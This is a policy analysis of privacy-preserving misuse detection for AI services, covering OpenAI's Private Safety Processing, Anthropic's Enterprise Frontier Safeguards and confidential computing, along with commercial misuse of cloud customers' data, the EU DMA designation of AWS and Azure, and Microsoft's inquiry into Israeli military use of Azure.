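Keeping prompts from Anthropic removes one temptation to commercial abuse, because Anthropic sells tools that compete with some of its customers' products. But AWS may compete with the start-up too, since it sells a service called AWS Security Agent. AWS can already follow the start-up's growth through its bills, and a dishonest AWS employee with access to the prompts could also learn how the start-up's product works.

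AWS's terms restrict use of the stored data to detecting violations. A separate clause lets AWS use customer content to improve some of its other AI services, but the June 9 terms don't list Bedrock among them. These limits are useful, and a customer could sue if AWS broke them, but the customer would first have to discover the misuse. A tamper-proof access log that customers could inspect would make discovery more likely. Anthropic offers eligible organisations access logs for the data it holds, and AWS could strengthen its promise by doing the same for review on Bedrock.

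AWS holds the account details, payment records and recent prompts, so police with a warrant can connect a request to a customer without approaching Anthropic separately.

However, Anthropic is less able to detect misuse. It knows most about how its safeguards fail, but if someone defeats them on Bedrock, it can't read the conversation and has to rely on AWS's reviewers to recognise and describe the technique. The April policy let AWS send developers anonymised statistics from its classifiers, but the November version no longer contains that provision.

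An attacker can also split a campaign among platforms. Anthropic would then hold only the prompts sent through its own service, and no company could search the whole campaign for patterns unless the companies shared information about suspicious accounts.

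## Misuse detection designed to keep providers from reading customer data

Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention rule because some attacks can be detected only by comparing many requests. A program can do this without showing the requests to anyone at the company that runs it. OpenAI announced a system based on this idea, Private Safety Processing (PSP), in August 2026. Anthropic followed in September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Both are for business customers.

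Suppose a user makes four requests from one account over two weeks. The user asks how a hospital chain's remote-login software works, then for help with a script that checks a long list of web addresses, then what an error message from a backup server means, and finally how to compress and copy a large folder faster. An IT worker could ask for any of these. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that OpenAI justifies its system with a similar case.

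### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

Before PSP, OpenAI's safety software separately checked each request from a customer with zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that PSP looks for patterns across related requests, while the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. If the software finds a pattern, the customer receives the full alert, but OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity. OpenAI staff can't see the requests unless the customer chooses to share them.

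*What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, from the consulting firm Convective, describes how OpenAI's system works, based on the company's implementation guide. When a classifier refers a request for further checks or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft, where they expire after 30 days. The customer must not set its storage to delete them sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and each record's location. If the customer manages its own key, OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt the record.

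So PSP doesn't necessarily store the whole series. If the sampling rule picked a hypothetical 5% of requests at random and the classifier referred none, the chance of storing at least two of the four would be:

1 − 0.95^4 − 4 × 0.05 × 0.95^3 ≈ 0.014

The software would have something to compare only about 1.4% of the time, but the chance rises to about 60% for a campaign of 40 requests. PSP's success against short campaigns therefore probably depends on a classifier that refers mildly suspicious requests as well as obvious violations. OpenAI may also have clues in metadata derived from customers' content, such as classifier scores. Its developer documentation distinguishes this metadata from the content itself, and ZDR removes only the content from the company's logs.

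If the software connects the four requests, OpenAI might learn that the account triggered a severe alert about hacking. It can use that to decide whether to restrict the account. The customer can look up the requests, find out who made them, and appeal.

OpenAI can also withdraw ZDR for particular models and customers if it gives them written notice in advance. Its documentation describes three arrangements:

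| Arrangement | Stored content | When OpenAI's staff may read it |
|---|---|---|
| ZDR with PSP | In storage the customer controls | If the customer shares it |
| Private Retention with PSP | In encrypted logs on infrastructure that OpenAI manages | If the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | Content that OpenAI's classifiers flag | When a classifier has flagged it |

OpenAI uses Safety Retention only when it needs to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". Under any of these arrangements, it keeps images that may show child sexual abuse and has staff check them.

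Private Retention has an exception for reviews required by law, but it is unclear whether OpenAI could decrypt the logs by itself to carry one out. In August, OpenAI said its staff would have no copy of the keys to content it stored for customers. If that applies to these logs, OpenAI would need the customer's help with the review. Otherwise, customers are relying on OpenAI's policy to keep its staff from reading the logs.

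OpenAI was still testing PSP with early customers in August. Convective gives September 22 as the start of a phased rollout to API customers, who connect their own software to OpenAI's models. OpenAI's documentation now lists PSP among its data controls and refers customers to a technical white paper. Customers must get approval for ZDR, according to the same documentation. Consumer ChatGPT plans are not eligible, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*.

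### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar division of work. The customer can keep its records in its own account at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, under its own keys and access rules. Anthropic's software examines a "rolling window of traffic" for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons and the use of stolen login details. If the software connected the four requests, it would alert the customer directly, and the customer's staff would investigate.

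The announcement doesn't state whether Anthropic receives a copy of the alert, a point on which OpenAI is clearer. Anthropic says EFS requires no human review by its employees, which is weaker than saying they can never look. Eight members of a security group for large US financial institutions helped with the design. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes the group's president, Scott DePasquale, as saying the members defined "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look". This suggests some exceptions exist, but the announcement doesn't list them.

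Customers can choose separately to store the data themselves, to manage the keys, and to allow only automated review. A company could therefore truthfully say it used EFS while still allowing Anthropic's staff to read its prompts, so its clients would need to ask which options it had turned on.

The Stack reports that customers can also apply their own retention policies to the data. Unless Anthropic sets a minimum retention period, a customer could delete its records every night, leaving no way to connect requests made two weeks apart.

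Anthropic planned to introduce EFS in phases from fall 2026. Its application page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, lists broad availability that fall as a goal and doesn't guarantee applicants access. Until EFS is ready, eligible customers get ordinary ZDR, which prevents the comparison across requests that Anthropic considers necessary. By its own account, the company is therefore watching these customers less closely than it should, presumably because it would otherwise lose their business.

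### What customer-held keys prevent

A curious employee at OpenAI or Anthropic can't simply open a record that is kept in a customer's storage and encrypted with the customer's key. For the six-person start-up, this would be an improvement over human review on Bedrock, where a reviewer could see its clients' vulnerable code just because the prompts looked like an attacker's.

The detection software still has to read the code, so the customer has to let it use the key. Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)* describes this arrangement, already in use for some other data. The customer creates a key in its cloud provider's key service, Anthropic's systems use the key, and the cloud provider's audit log records every use. If EFS works the same way, a customer could notice if Anthropic decrypted ten times as much as usual. The log wouldn't show what the software did with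 the text, and the key wouldn't protect prompts while the model was processing them.

"Customer-controlled" storage usually still runs on a cloud provider's machines. A Bedrock customer that uses EFS, for example, will keep its records in its own AWS account. This keeps the records from AWS's prompt reviewers, but the customer still depends on AWS's general promise not to look inside its account.

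Customer-held keys do little to prevent commercial misuse of metadata, because a start-up's bills still show its cloud provider how fast it is growing. But they can reduce what a court or government can obtain from an AI developer. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, mentions a copyright lawsuit in which OpenAI had to produce 20 million user chats. A developer can't hand over chats that it doesn't hold or can't decrypt. The court could still order the customer to produce them, but the customer would know about the order and could contest it.

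### Confidential computing and attestation

Under both systems, customers have to trust what the detection software does after it decrypts their data. Confidential computing could let them check part of this. The processor encrypts a region of memory with a key that stays inside the chip. The cloud provider can start and stop the program running there, but staff who inspect the memory see only scrambled data.

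Before sending anything, the customer needs to know that the right program is running in that region. It finds out through remote attestation, which usually works like this:

1. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the program, a long number that changes if anyone alters the program at all.
2. The customer sends a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old proof.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint and the random number with a secret key that its manufacturer vouches for.
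4. The customer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the version it has approved.
5. If they match, the customer's key service releases the decryption key to that program.

Developers can protect their models in the same way. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a design in which the model's weights become readable only inside protected memory, after both sides have passed attestation. Large models run on AI chips as well as the main processor, so the protection has to cover both.

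For misuse detection, the protected program could read the four requests and release only a category and a severity. This would give customers technical evidence for claims that OpenAI and Anthropic otherwise ask them to trust. Neither company mentions confidential computing in its announcement. But Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds privacy-preserving infrastructure, argues in the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that it can support strong safety checks without routine human access. The talk also lists problems with such designs, including how to handle appeals, incidents and software updates.

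According to the LessWrong essay, Apple, Google and Meta already run AI services on confidential computing, but users must still trust the chip maker, outside network operators and the abuse-monitoring system. A chip maker that signed a false attestation, by mistake or under government pressure, would defeat the system's privacy protection.

Researchers have also broken protected memory several times. Some attacks come from other software on the same machine, which works out secrets from how long operations take or which parts of memory the protected program uses. In others, someone attaches equipment to the wires between the processor and its memory. Researchers who did this in 2025 recovered signing keys that an attacker could use to forge attestations. Chip makers can often fix the software attacks with updates, but they generally don't promise protection against hardware tampering. Cloud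 providers own the hardware, so confidential computing protects data much better against a curious employee than against a provider, or a government behind it, that is determined to read the data.

### A bank employee

Suppose the four requests come from an employee in a bank's IT department who is planning to break into the hospital chain. Customer-held evidence works well here. The bank receives the alert, opens the stored prompts and matches the login to a person. Its security team can tell whether the employee had a work reason to deal with the hospital's software, which neither AI company would know without asking. The bank can then block the account, keep the records and call the police without showing its other employees' prompts to an outsider.

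The same would be true if a thief had stolen the employee's password. The bank could ask the employee, who would say that the requests weren't theirs.

This depends on the bank wanting to know. Its managers might prefer to dismiss the employee quietly and never warn the hospital. Under PSP, OpenAI would at least have a record of a severe alert and could ask the bank what happened. If EFS alerts go only to customers, Anthropic would have no reason to ask. The employee might also be one of the log administrators, so the bank should let someone else control whether logs are deleted.

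The bank could also abuse its control of the records, which show what employees have asked the model. A manager could search them for a whistleblower. Many employers can already see what staff do on company systems, but a store of prompts that the company must keep for safety reasons gives them more to search. OpenAI and Anthropic could require customers to use the stored prompts only for security investigations, though they would have trouble enforcing this.

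### A front company

Now suppose the same four requests come from a small consulting firm that criminals have set up as a front. The firm would first have to qualify, because OpenAI and Anthropic offer these arrangements only to eligible customers. A six-month-old company with no clients ought to face harder questions than a well-known bank, which would pass easily. This screening is probably the strongest protection either system has against a front company, but criminals could evade the identity checks it relies on by buying a respectable business.

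If the firm qualifies, the criminals receive the alert. They learn that the software has flagged their activity and possibly which requests triggered it. They can then change their wording, spread the work over more accounts and use the alerts to test whether the changes helped. The detailed alerts that an honest security team needs for its investigation would also help an attacker avoid detection.

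OpenAI would know the alert's category and severity, which should be enough to suspend the account. But it couldn't easily tell the front company from the start-up, since both would produce severe alerts about hacking. The start-up could appeal by sharing its prompts, but that would show OpenAI the code it had promised its clients to protect. The criminals could share a few harmless prompts, or nothing. To see more, OpenAI could move the firm to Safety Retention, but its rules require written notice first, which would give the criminals time to leave.

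They could also destroy the evidence. OpenAI tells customers not to set their storage to delete records early, but a customer that controls the storage may still be able to delete them by hand. OpenAI's index might then show that records were missing, which would be suspicious, but the police couldn't learn from it what the criminals had asked for. By the time the hospital noticed the intrusion, investigators might have only metadata and the alert, which could still be enough to identify the people behind the company.

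Major cloud storage services have a setting that prevents anyone, including the account's owner, from deleting a record before a fixed date. OpenAI and Anthropic could require it for these records. The criminals could still destroy the encryption key, which would leave investigators with 30 days of unreadable data. An independent custodian could hold a spare key and use it only under a warrant, but this would give thieves and governments another place to look for it. OpenAI could also store a fingerprint of each record in its index. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the content, but would later show whether a suspect had handed over the original or an edited version.

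The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), says OpenAI wants to handle the alert and leave the case to the customer. He says evidence must still be gathered under zero retention, but the work shifts to the customer. This is reasonable for a bank with a large security department, but if the customer is a front company, the suspect controls the evidence.

### Error rates, audits and changes of scope

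Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, so we can't compare these systems with ordinary retention and human review. False alarms would matter a lot to a large customer. If 50,000 people at a bank used the model and the software wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of them each week, the security team would have 50 innocent colleagues to investigate and might soon stop reading the alerts carefully.

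Keeping content from the developers also makes these errors harder to measure. When a reviewer at Anthropic reads a flagged conversation, the company learns whether its classifier was right. If only the customer reads it, Anthropic needs the customer to report back. The companies could ask customers to mark each alert as real or false without sending any content. Honest customers would probably do this, but a front company would mark every alert as false. To find out what the software misses, testers could run simulated attacks through the accounts of consenting customers and count how many produce an alert.

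It is also unclear who will audit the detection software. The banks that advised Anthropic have a strong interest in privacy, but helping to design a system isn't the same as inspecting its code. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced that four outside organisations would evaluate the company's alignment work, safeguards and monitoring systems from inside. Assessors with that access could examine PSP, and publishing their findings on its errors and privacy would be useful.

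An audit would go out of date when the software changed. A system that looks for cyberattacks and biological weapons could just as easily look for leaks to journalists, criticism of a government or interest in a competitor's products. The developer could add a category without moving any data or asking for a new key. The recipient of an alert in the category "leaks to journalists" could then infer that someone at the customer's company was probably talking to the press, even if the alert included no content.

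Attestation could expose such a change, since new software has a new fingerprint. But the fingerprint must also cover the classifier's weights and its list of categories, or the developer could load a new list into the same approved program. A fingerprint also doesn't show what the program does. Someone has to read the code to learn that, and OpenAI and Anthropic have a good reason not to publish it, because attackers would study it for weaknesses. An independent auditor could inspect each version privately and add its fingerprint to a public list, and customers' key services could refuse any version not on the list.

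The auditor would have to work fast. When someone discovers a new way around a model's safeguards, the developer may want to change its detection software within hours, and a review that took weeks would leave every customer exposed. An emergency update could take effect immediately if the developer announced it publicly and the auditor inspected it within a few days. Until that inspection, customers would again have to trust the developer, but they would know that the software had changed.

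## Amazon's use of sellers' data and the evidence on commercial misuse

Technical barriers can stop a cloud provider's staff from reading customers' prompts, but not from seeing the billing records that would help the provider compete with a customer. Access to such data and an incentive to exploit them don't prove that a provider has done so. The best-known allegation of this kind concerned Amazon's online shop, not its cloud business, AWS.

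### The marketplace case

Amazon sells goods on its website and lets independent sellers offer theirs there too, often in competition with it. It handles the sellers' orders, so it has data on much of their business. In July 2019 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, began investigating how Amazon used this data.

The European Commission's *Commission sends Statement of Objections to Amazon* (2020) alleged that Amazon systematically relied on sellers' non-public data to benefit its own retail business. The data included visits to sellers' offers, delivery records, past performance and guarantee claims, according to SCL's *European Commission says Amazon has breached EU competition laws*. EUbusiness reported the preliminary finding that Amazon's retail employees could see very large quantities of these data, and that the data also flowed directly into the retail business's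 automated systems. Amazon could therefore concentrate on products that independent sellers had already shown to be popular, and adjust its own offers to theirs.

Amazon disputed the allegations but offered in 2022 to change its practices. Margrethe Vestager said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Vestager* that the European Commission consulted sellers, publishers, carriers and academics about the offer and then asked Amazon to improve it. The Commission announced in *Commission accepts commitments by Amazon barring it from using marketplace seller data* (2022) that the improved commitments were legally binding.

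Under these commitments, Amazon may not use sellers' non-public data to benefit its retail operations. An independent trustee monitors compliance, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Amazon commitments over data and Prime* (2023). SCL's *European Commission accepts commitments by Amazon* (2022) reports that, after the consultation, Amazon agreed to strengthen the trustee's powers and give sellers a way to complain. If Amazon breaks its commitments, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without proving that the company broke competition law.

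The European Commission never proved that in the original case either. When it consulted on Amazon's offer, it explained that this type of decision binds a company without finding an infringement. Britain's competition authority, the CMA, ended a similar investigation the same way in November 2023 with its *Decision to accept binding commitments under the Competition Act 1998 from Amazon* (2023).

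The case can't show that AWS uses its customers' data to help Amazon's other businesses, but it does show how such misuse might work. Amazon already held the sellers' data for a legitimate reason, just as a cloud provider holds records of chip-hours for billing. Much of the alleged use was also automatic, so a rule that only stopped employees from opening rivals' files wouldn't have prevented it.

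The comparison is weaker in other respects. A retailer that sees a kettle selling well can quickly stock the same kettle, but a cloud provider that sees use of a security tool growing still has to build a good one of its own. Large cloud customers can also negotiate contracts that restrict what the provider does with their data, while a small seller usually has to accept the marketplace's terms.

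### Cloud companies and the AI labs they fund

*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a report by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition and consumer protection agency, deals more directly with AI. FTC staff obtained internal documents on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested between $2.55 billion and $13.75 billion in each partnership.

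The documents showed that partnerships gave cloud companies model specifications, development methods and, in some cases, rights to test or sell the labs' technology. At least one partnership allowed employees to work inside the partner company, an arrangement one respondent called "the primary vehicle" for transferring knowledge. At least one cloud company received customer counts for its partner's own service, and one saw weekly revenue trends. Another described its partnership as a "crystal ball" for predicting what infrastructure AI would need.

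The incentive was just as clear, because all three cloud companies develop models that may compete with their partners'. One company saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model caught up. A respondent discussed the danger of cloud companies "cloning" their partners' research.

The nearest thing to harmful conduct was a plan by at least one cloud company to train its own models on the outputs of its partner's models. The FTC didn't name the company or establish that it carried out the plan or lacked its partner's permission. The FTC also listed the sharing of outputs among the things the partnerships permitted. If a lab agrees to share its outputs in return for billions of dollars, the cloud company isn't abusing its position as a host by using them.

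Most cloud customers have no such agreement, so the FTC's findings on model platforms matter more to them. A platform's owner can see how often customers use each model, including those from developers in which it has no stake. At least one cloud company compared usage of its own models with usage of other companies' models and based business decisions on the results. The comparison might have been harmless, since any business needs to know which of its products sell, but a cloud company could also use it to decide which rival's model to imitate. The FTC left open whether any company had done so.

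The FTC's staff expressly did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and their documents date from no later than September 2024. The agency's leaders disagreed about the report. Lina Khan, then its chair, said in the FTC's announcement that such partnerships can "reveal sensitive information that can undermine fair competition". Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson dissented in part, joined by another commissioner (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*).

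### Nvidia and the clouds' customers

Cloud providers' suppliers might also want customer data. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relays a report in The Information that Nvidia requires smaller clouds to hand over lists of their customers before it allocates chips, and to state how much computing power each customer needs. Nvidia declined to comment and hasn't published the requirements.

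The November export rule gives Nvidia a legitimate reason to ask. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that some sellers go further than the rule by refusing to supply clouds that rent any capacity to Chinese firms.

But checking compliance with the rule requires much less information than Nvidia reportedly demands. A cloud provider could identify the customers linked to the listed countries, state how much computing power they rent and certify that its other customers have no such links. An auditor could check the certificate without giving Nvidia the names of customers such as French hospitals and American start-ups.

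A full list would be commercially valuable to Nvidia, which could use it to approach the largest customers directly or to favour clouds whose customers might otherwise switch to a competitor's chips. Nvidia also has a financial interest in which clouds succeed. Faisal reports that it has disclosed potential purchasing commitments to them of up to $32 billion. None of this shows that Nvidia has misused a list.

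### Would oversight duties increase abuse?

The argument that oversight would increase commercial misuse has four premises:

1. Oversight would give providers useful data that they don't already have.
2. Providers would gain more by exploiting the data than they would lose.
3. The data would reach people or systems able to exploit them.
4. Customers and regulators would rarely discover the misuse, or would respond too weakly to deter it.

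A duty to keep billing records for longer would add little to what providers already know, because a competitor mainly cares about recent figures. Other duties would reveal more, and storing prompts would reveal the most. A customer's statement of what it plans to build could disclose an unreleased product, and a ledger shared among providers would show each of them what their rivals' customers were doing.

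Damage to a provider's reputation, the usual reason given for why misuse wouldn't be profitable, is a real deterrent only if customers learn of the misuse and can leave. A provider that copied a large customer's product might lose $100 million a year in revenue from that customer, along with several other customers. When AWS openly required customers to share their prompts with Anthropic, they complained, and AWS later switched to review by its own staff. Customers can't complain about a use of their data that they don't know about. Leaving is also hard, as the Commission found in its 2026 investigation of AWS and Microsoft's cloud, Azure.

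Providers can separate teams internally to keep data from people who would exploit it. Separation should work well for identity documents, which only a small compliance team needs to see. It is harder for usage data, because billing, sales, engineering and planning teams all have ordinary reasons to use it. The senior managers who decide what products to build may also supervise both the teams with access to the data and those without it. In the Amazon case, the data allegedly flowed through software, so a provider would have to separate its systems as well as its staff.

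Contracts can ban misuse and let a customer sue, but the customer would have to prove where the provider got its idea. If AWS launched a tool like the six-person start-up's, the company could say it had read the start-up's website or noticed the same demand in the market. The start-up would struggle to disprove this without AWS's internal records. An independent auditor could examine those records, but only if someone paid for the audit and the provider had kept a log of who used the data.

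Competition authorities can demand internal documents, as the FTC did, but they are slow. The Commission's Amazon case took more than three years from the opening of the investigation to the binding commitments, and by then a start-up might have gone out of business. The law the Commission used also applies only to dominant companies. Its preliminary view was that Amazon dominated marketplace services in France and Germany, but dominance might be harder to show for a cloud company with several large competitors.

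The argument therefore has some force, but mostly against duties that give providers new kinds of information. Requiring a provider to preserve billing records for investigators would add little temptation to misuse data, but requiring it to collect business plans or store prompts would add considerably more, unless the same law made misuse easier to detect.

### New EU duties on AWS and Azure

The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) addresses some of the weaknesses of ordinary competition law by setting rules in advance for "gatekeepers", companies that the European Commission designates because many businesses depend on them to reach customers. On 8 December 2026, the Commission designated cloud services for the first time. According to its announcement, *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, AWS and Azure are the two largest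 cloud providers in the EU, and their proprietary technology makes it hard for businesses to switch. Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply.

Article 6(2), the most relevant rule, forbids a gatekeeper from using non-public data to compete with its business users if they or their customers generated or provided that data while using its service. The ban covers aggregated data and anything the gatekeeper can infer from its users' commercial activities. AWS would probably break this rule if it used the start-up's rising chip-hours to plan a rival security tool, provided the start-up or its clients were in the EU. The rule would probably also cover identity documents that customers submitted for a safety check.

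In the text published by the Council of the EU, one of the act's introductory recitals, which guide its interpretation, applies the ban to the whole company, including units that don't compete with the customer. Another extends the ban to data that businesses generate by using cloud services, but still lets a gatekeeper use aggregated data for supporting services such as data analytics. Aggregation would protect the start-up, whose figures would be hard to pick out among thousands of others, better than it would protect a large AI lab, whose usage might make up most of the total.

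The gatekeeper must also show that it complies, so a customer doesn't have to prove misuse first. It is not allowed to stop customers from reporting suspected breaches to the authorities. Business users can request free, real-time access to the data their use generates, which might show the start-up what AWS holds about it, but not who at Amazon has looked at it. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*).

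Other duties make it easier for customers to leave, which should make reputation matter more. Kirkwood points to rules on moving data to another provider and switching between software services offered through a cloud. GeekRadar's *The EU names AWS and Azure cloud gatekeepers* (2026) notes a separate January deadline on the fees providers charge customers who switch. Lower fees would help, but a business that has built its software around AWS's own tools would still have to rewrite it.

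The December decision doesn't cover Google's cloud, smaller clouds or Nvidia's chip sales. *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft criticised the omission of Google's cloud. Article 6(2) may not cover financial forecasts that a lab gives to a cloud company that has invested in it, because the lab doesn't provide them by using the cloud. Amazon has said that it will challenge its designation in court. A third Commission investigation, into whether the DMA is suitable for cloud services, is still open, and Kirkwood observes that few of the DMA's articles were written with clouds in mind.

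### Safeguards an oversight law could include

Lawmakers could write limits on data use into the same law that requires providers to collect the data, so they don't have to rely on competition law to prevent misuse. The most important limit would allow a provider to use the data only to verify customers, investigate serious misuse and answer lawful demands. It should cover automated systems, AI training and every company in the same group.

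A ban that applied only to data collected for oversight would be easy to evade, because a provider could say that it had learned the same thing from its billing records. The law should therefore follow Article 6(2) and forbid providers from using customers' non-public data to compete with them, whatever the original reason for collecting the data. This wouldn't hinder investigations, because a provider that searches its records for an intruder isn't competing with its customers.

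Deletion dates are harder to set because old records can help solve crimes. Different data need different limits. A law might require providers to delete detailed hardware readings after a few weeks but let them keep identity records for two years after an account closes, as the 2024 US proposal did. Investigators who suspected a particular customer could ask an independent official to extend the period for that account alone. Deletion mainly protects against theft and later reuse, and it would do little against a competitor who reads a prompt on the day it arrives. Providers would also still need to keep invoices for tax purposes.

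Some data does not have to reach the provider. An independent company could check a customer's passports and ownership documents and tell the provider only whether the customer had passed. Police with a warrant could get the documents from that company. The company would be another target for thieves, but it would not sell rival cloud products.

The law could make misuse easier to detect by requiring providers to log every use of protected data, including transfers between automated systems, and to let an independent auditor inspect the logs. The auditor could also create fictitious customers with unusual needs and see whether the provider's salespeople then offered them something that met those needs. Amazon's commitments are a precedent for outside monitoring and a complaints channel, though the public would need to see the monitor's findings to judge how well these measures worked.

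Penalties have to reflect the chance of detection. If a provider expected to gain $50 million by copying a customer's product and had a 5% chance of being caught, a fine would need to exceed $1 billion to make the misuse unprofitable:

$50 million ÷ 0.05 = $1 billion

If logs and audits raised the chance of detection to 50%, a fine of just over $100 million would be enough. For Amazon and Microsoft, 10% of turnover would exceed either figure. But for a cloud company with an annual turnover of $2 billion, the maximum fine would be $200 million, which would deter the misuse only if detection were fairly likely. Audits therefore matter more for smaller providers, which can least afford them. A government that imposed oversight duties might have to pay part of the cost.

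## Microsoft's inquiry into Israeli military use of Azure

Rules that bar a cloud provider from looking at its customers' data can also prevent it from noticing that a customer is breaking its terms of service. Microsoft faced this problem in August 2025, when journalists reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft investigated without opening any of the customer's files, and in September it stopped providing some services to the unit.

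### The first review and the August reporting

In February 2025, an Associated Press investigation described by Fortune (2025) found that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology had soared after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. Employees and members of the public complained, so Microsoft carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm to investigate further.

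In May, Microsoft (2025) said that the reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents, and found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defense ministry had broken the company's terms. Microsoft admitted that it couldn't see how customers used software on their own servers, or what the Israeli government did on other companies' clouds. It didn't say whether the reviewers could tell what the ministry stored on Azure, which later proved more important.

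The Guardian published its investigation on 6 August with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call. The version in +972, *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, draws on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. It reports that Unit 8200, roughly Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, had stored recordings of millions of calls from Gaza and the West Bank. The unit's own servers had room only for the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, but it aimed to store "a million calls an hour" with Azure.

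According to the leaked documents, Microsoft held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands by July 2025, and smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. The journalists couldn't tell how much of this belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of army units bought services from Microsoft. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the calls to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

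Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity and that it had not known about any surveillance of civilians. The Israeli military said it followed international law, and later denied that Microsoft had worked with it to store or process data. That denial is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement in May that it supplied the defense ministry with Azure cloud services.

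### The second review

On 15 August, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling, assisted by a technical consulting firm, to examine the new allegations. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith told employees on 25 September that the investigators had used financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and that Microsoft had never accessed the ministry's content. The records still supported "elements" of The Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft therefore disabled certain subscriptions.

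AP's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) reported that the review had found that Microsoft's products were helping to carry out mass surveillance. Smith's wording was more cautious, and he didn't claim to know what the files contained. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, adds that the company invited the ministry to show that its use complied with the terms, but doesn't record an answer. Microsoft seems to have acted on a well-supported suspicion that the ministry had failed to dispel. That is a reasonable standard for suspending a service, though too low for a criminal conviction.

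The second review may have succeeded partly because it started with a precise allegation. The Guardian had named a unit, a type of file and a country, so investigators knew which bills and emails to look for. The first review had examined whether Microsoft's technology had harmed people in Gaza, which the company's files were unlikely to show.

Microsoft's headquarters may also have lacked reliable information from its Israeli office. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported in May 2026 that the head of Microsoft Israel was leaving after an inquiry into whether local managers had been open about the ministry's use of Azure. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* describes doubts about the office's reports to global management. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and Microsoft declined to comment. If they are right, interviews with local staff were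 a weak basis for Microsoft's May 2025 statement.

### What the records could establish

Business records are good evidence of what a provider sold and what its employees wrote, but much weaker evidence of what a customer did.

| Question | What business records can show | What they may leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Who used the service? | The contract, the subscriptions and engineers' messages | Which unit was behind a subscription bought by a ministry |
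| What did it store? | The volume, the location and any description the customer gave | What is in the files |
| Which AI tools did it use? | Charges for services such as translation | Whose words the tools translated, and why |
| What did Microsoft's staff know? | What they put in writing | What they heard in meetings or guessed |

The volume of data alone does not show what was stored. The Guardian equated 11,500 terabytes with roughly 200 million hours of audio, but the same space would hold about 4.6 million hours of drone video at 2.5 gigabytes an hour, and that video might have nothing to do with phone calls.

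Billing records could narrow this down, because cloud storage services commonly charge for each write operation as well as for the space used. A two-minute call at the sound quality implied by The Guardian's figures takes up about 2 megabytes, so 11,500 terabytes of such calls would be nearly 6 billion files. If the customer stored video in 1-gigabyte files, the same space would hold only 11.5 million. Microsoft could have estimated the typical file size without opening any files, though a customer could disguise this by packing thousands of calls into one large file. Neither Smith nor the final summary mentions such a test.

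Smith thanked The Guardian because some of its sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". This is a fair point about the intelligence officers, who could describe how the unit chose targets or found pretexts for arrests, details that no invoice would have shown.

It is less convincing about the rest, much of which came from Microsoft's own documents. According to +972 Magazine, the unit had told Microsoft it intended to move up to 70% of its data to Azure, including secret and top secret material. Microsoft's engineers were in daily contact with the unit, and the company expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. One intelligence source said executives at the Israeli subsidiary weren't supposed to know exactly what the data was, but could easily guess when the unit said it had run out of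 space for audio files. Microsoft could have investigated all of this in May without breaking its promise to customers.

### What happened after the cut-off

The decision doesn't seem to have deprived Israel of the recordings. Microsoft cut off Unit 8200 seven weeks after The Guardian's article, and *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (The Decoder, 2026) relays later reporting that the unit appeared to have moved the data out of the country and planned to transfer it to AWS. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) notes that Israeli newspapers quoted military officials as saying the unit had backed up its data and lost no operational capability. However, *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (Israel Hayom, 2025) reports that the unit lost access to Microsoft's large-scale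 processing and AI analysis tools.

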